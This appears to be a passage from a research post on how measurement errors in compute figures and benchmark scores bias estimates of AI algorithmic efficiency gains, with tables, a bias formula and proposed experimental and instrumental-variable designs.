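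Training compute is still growing 5× a year, but some of that growth can't last. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that the length of training runs has grown about 1.4× a year, and projects that runs will reach a practical limit of around nine months by about 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, compute growth would fall to about 3.6× a year unless companies used more chips to make up for it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time needed to build it. As compute growth slows, a forecast that attributes all progress to compute is more likely to be too low than too high, unless efficiency gains slow too.

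### The direction of each error

| Mechanism | Measure affected | Direction | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error in compute figures | Efficiency gain | Too high | The errors are unrelated to true compute and quality |
| Better methods go with larger runs | Efficiency gain | Too low | True among models of the same age |
| Better methods go with smaller runs | Efficiency gain | Too high | True among models of the same age |
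| Release date left out of the regression | Effect of compute | Too high | Compute and methods improved together |
| Compute inferred from benchmark scores | Efficiency gain | Too low | The analyst uses the same scores to measure the gain |
| Teacher's compute left out | Efficiency gain | Too high | Distillation becomes more common |
| Post-training compute left out | Growth of training compute | Too low | Its share of the total rises |
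| Contamination and training towards the test | Growth of capability | Too high | The inflation increases over time |
| Saturation and wrong answer keys | Growth of capability | Too low | Scores approach the highest one possible |
| Random error in scores | None on average | Wider intervals | The outcome is a continuous score and the error doesn't drift |
| All progress credited to compute | Forecast | Too low if compute slows, too high if it speeds up | Efficiency doesn't depend on compute |

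Errors in growth of capability carry over to the efficiency gain in the same direction, because methods get credit for whatever compute doesn't explain.

### Whether the errors cancel

Errors in opposite directions can cancel, but nothing makes them do so. The lecture notes *Measurement error* give a formula for random error and an omitted variable acting together. In the notation used here it becomes

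b = β × (V + C) ÷ (V + s),

where C is now the covariance between true compute and unseen quality. The two errors cancel only if C equals s, which would be a coincidence.

The table applies this formula to the earlier example, with a true efficiency gain of 3× a year. The assumptions are that a typical model's unseen quality is about 2.7 times better or worse than the average for its year, and that the correlation between this quality and compute is −0.5, 0 or 0.5.

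| Uncertainty in each compute figure | Better methods go with smaller runs | No link | Better methods go with larger runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9× | 3× | 1.8× |
| Factor of 3 | 9.9× | 4.0× | 2.3× |
| Factor of 10 | 35× | 10× | 4.8× |
| Factor of 31 | 254× | 45× | 16× |

Nine of the twelve estimates are too high and two are too low. For the errors to cancel, the correlation between compute and quality would have to be 0.98 if compute is off by a factor of 10, but only about 0.2 if it is off by a factor of 3. A positive correlation can therefore outweigh small errors in compute but not large ones. The table shows that one true rate could produce almost all of the published range, which runs from 1.1× to 300× a year. The assumed spreads are guesses, so the table can't show why the published estimates vary that much.

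The extent to which the errors cancel can also change over time. Leading laboratories now publish less about their training runs than they did in 2020, so compute figures for recent models are less certain. That would make estimated efficiency gains rise over the years even if the true gain stayed the same. Economists debating the productivity slowdown likewise had to ask whether measurement error had grown.

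### Designs that could settle the sign

Experimenters can remove the selection problem by deciding how much compute each method gets, because the size of a run then can't depend on the quality of the method. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. A laboratory could take methods from several years, choose the size of each training run at random and compare the results. Patel and Han's grid of old and new recipes and datasets came close to this, but its runs used at most 10^19 FLOP.

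Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest algorithmic advances in the past needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, so small runs can't settle everything. Somebody would have to retrain old methods at modern scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the LSTM's performance to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At 30% of its peak speed, one H100 chip performs about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so 500 of them could do that run in about a day. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take 10,000 chips about 39 days. LSTMs read text in order and would probably use the chips less efficiently, and researchers would need many trial runs to find good settings. Even so, a large company could easily afford the smaller experiment, which would replace an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude with a measurement.

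Without experiments, an analyst can look for an instrument, meaning something that changes how much compute developers use but is otherwise unrelated to the quality of their methods. US export controls on AI chips limited Chinese developers' compute from October 2022, but they also changed those developers' methods. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers responded with more efficient models and software. *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a conference paper from April 2026, finds that gains in benchmark performance followed each phase of the restrictions, so an analyst who treated the controls as a valid instrument could conclude that less compute makes models better.

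*Innovation Under Resource Constraints* (Boudou and McKeon, 2024) uses a better source of variation, from American academic research. Scientists applied for time on a network of supercomputers, and a committee judged how much each project needed. Demand always exceeded supply, so administrators cut the allocations by a formula. Across 711 projects, after adjusting for need, 10% more computing time led to 15% more papers and moved researchers toward newer and less popular topics. An AI company that rationed compute by formula could run the same analysis, but extra compute would probably change its researchers' methods as well. The estimate would therefore be useful for forecasting what happens when growth in compute slows, but it would overstate the effect of compute with methods held fixed.

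Random error in compute figures is easier to correct. Epoch AI sometimes has enough information to estimate a model's compute both from its hardware and from its parameters and tokens. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, an analyst can use one as an instrument for the other, which removes the attenuation but not the selection problem. Hausman warns that instruments that predict the variable poorly can leave a large error in small samples while the reported uncertainty looks acceptable. He also warns that the usual procedure fails when the mismeasured variable enters an equation nonlinearly, as parameters and data do in the 2024 scaling law.

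Comparing only models with the same recipe, as Ho and colleagues did with the Llama families, avoids most of the selection problem and works best where the developer has published the compute. When compute figures are uncertain, narrower comparisons can make the estimate worse. Griliches and Mairesse, in *Production Functions*, found that economists who escaped transmission bias by using "thinner and thinner slices of data" made other problems worse. *Errors in Variables in Panel Data* explains that measurement errors matter more in comparisons within a single unit, such as one firm over time. Suppose an analyst compares only one laboratory's models, and their compute varies around its trend by a standard deviation of 1 in logs instead of 2. With figures uncertain by a factor of 3, the regression would recover 69% of compute's true effect instead of 90%, and a true efficiency gain of 3× a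 year would look like 9×.
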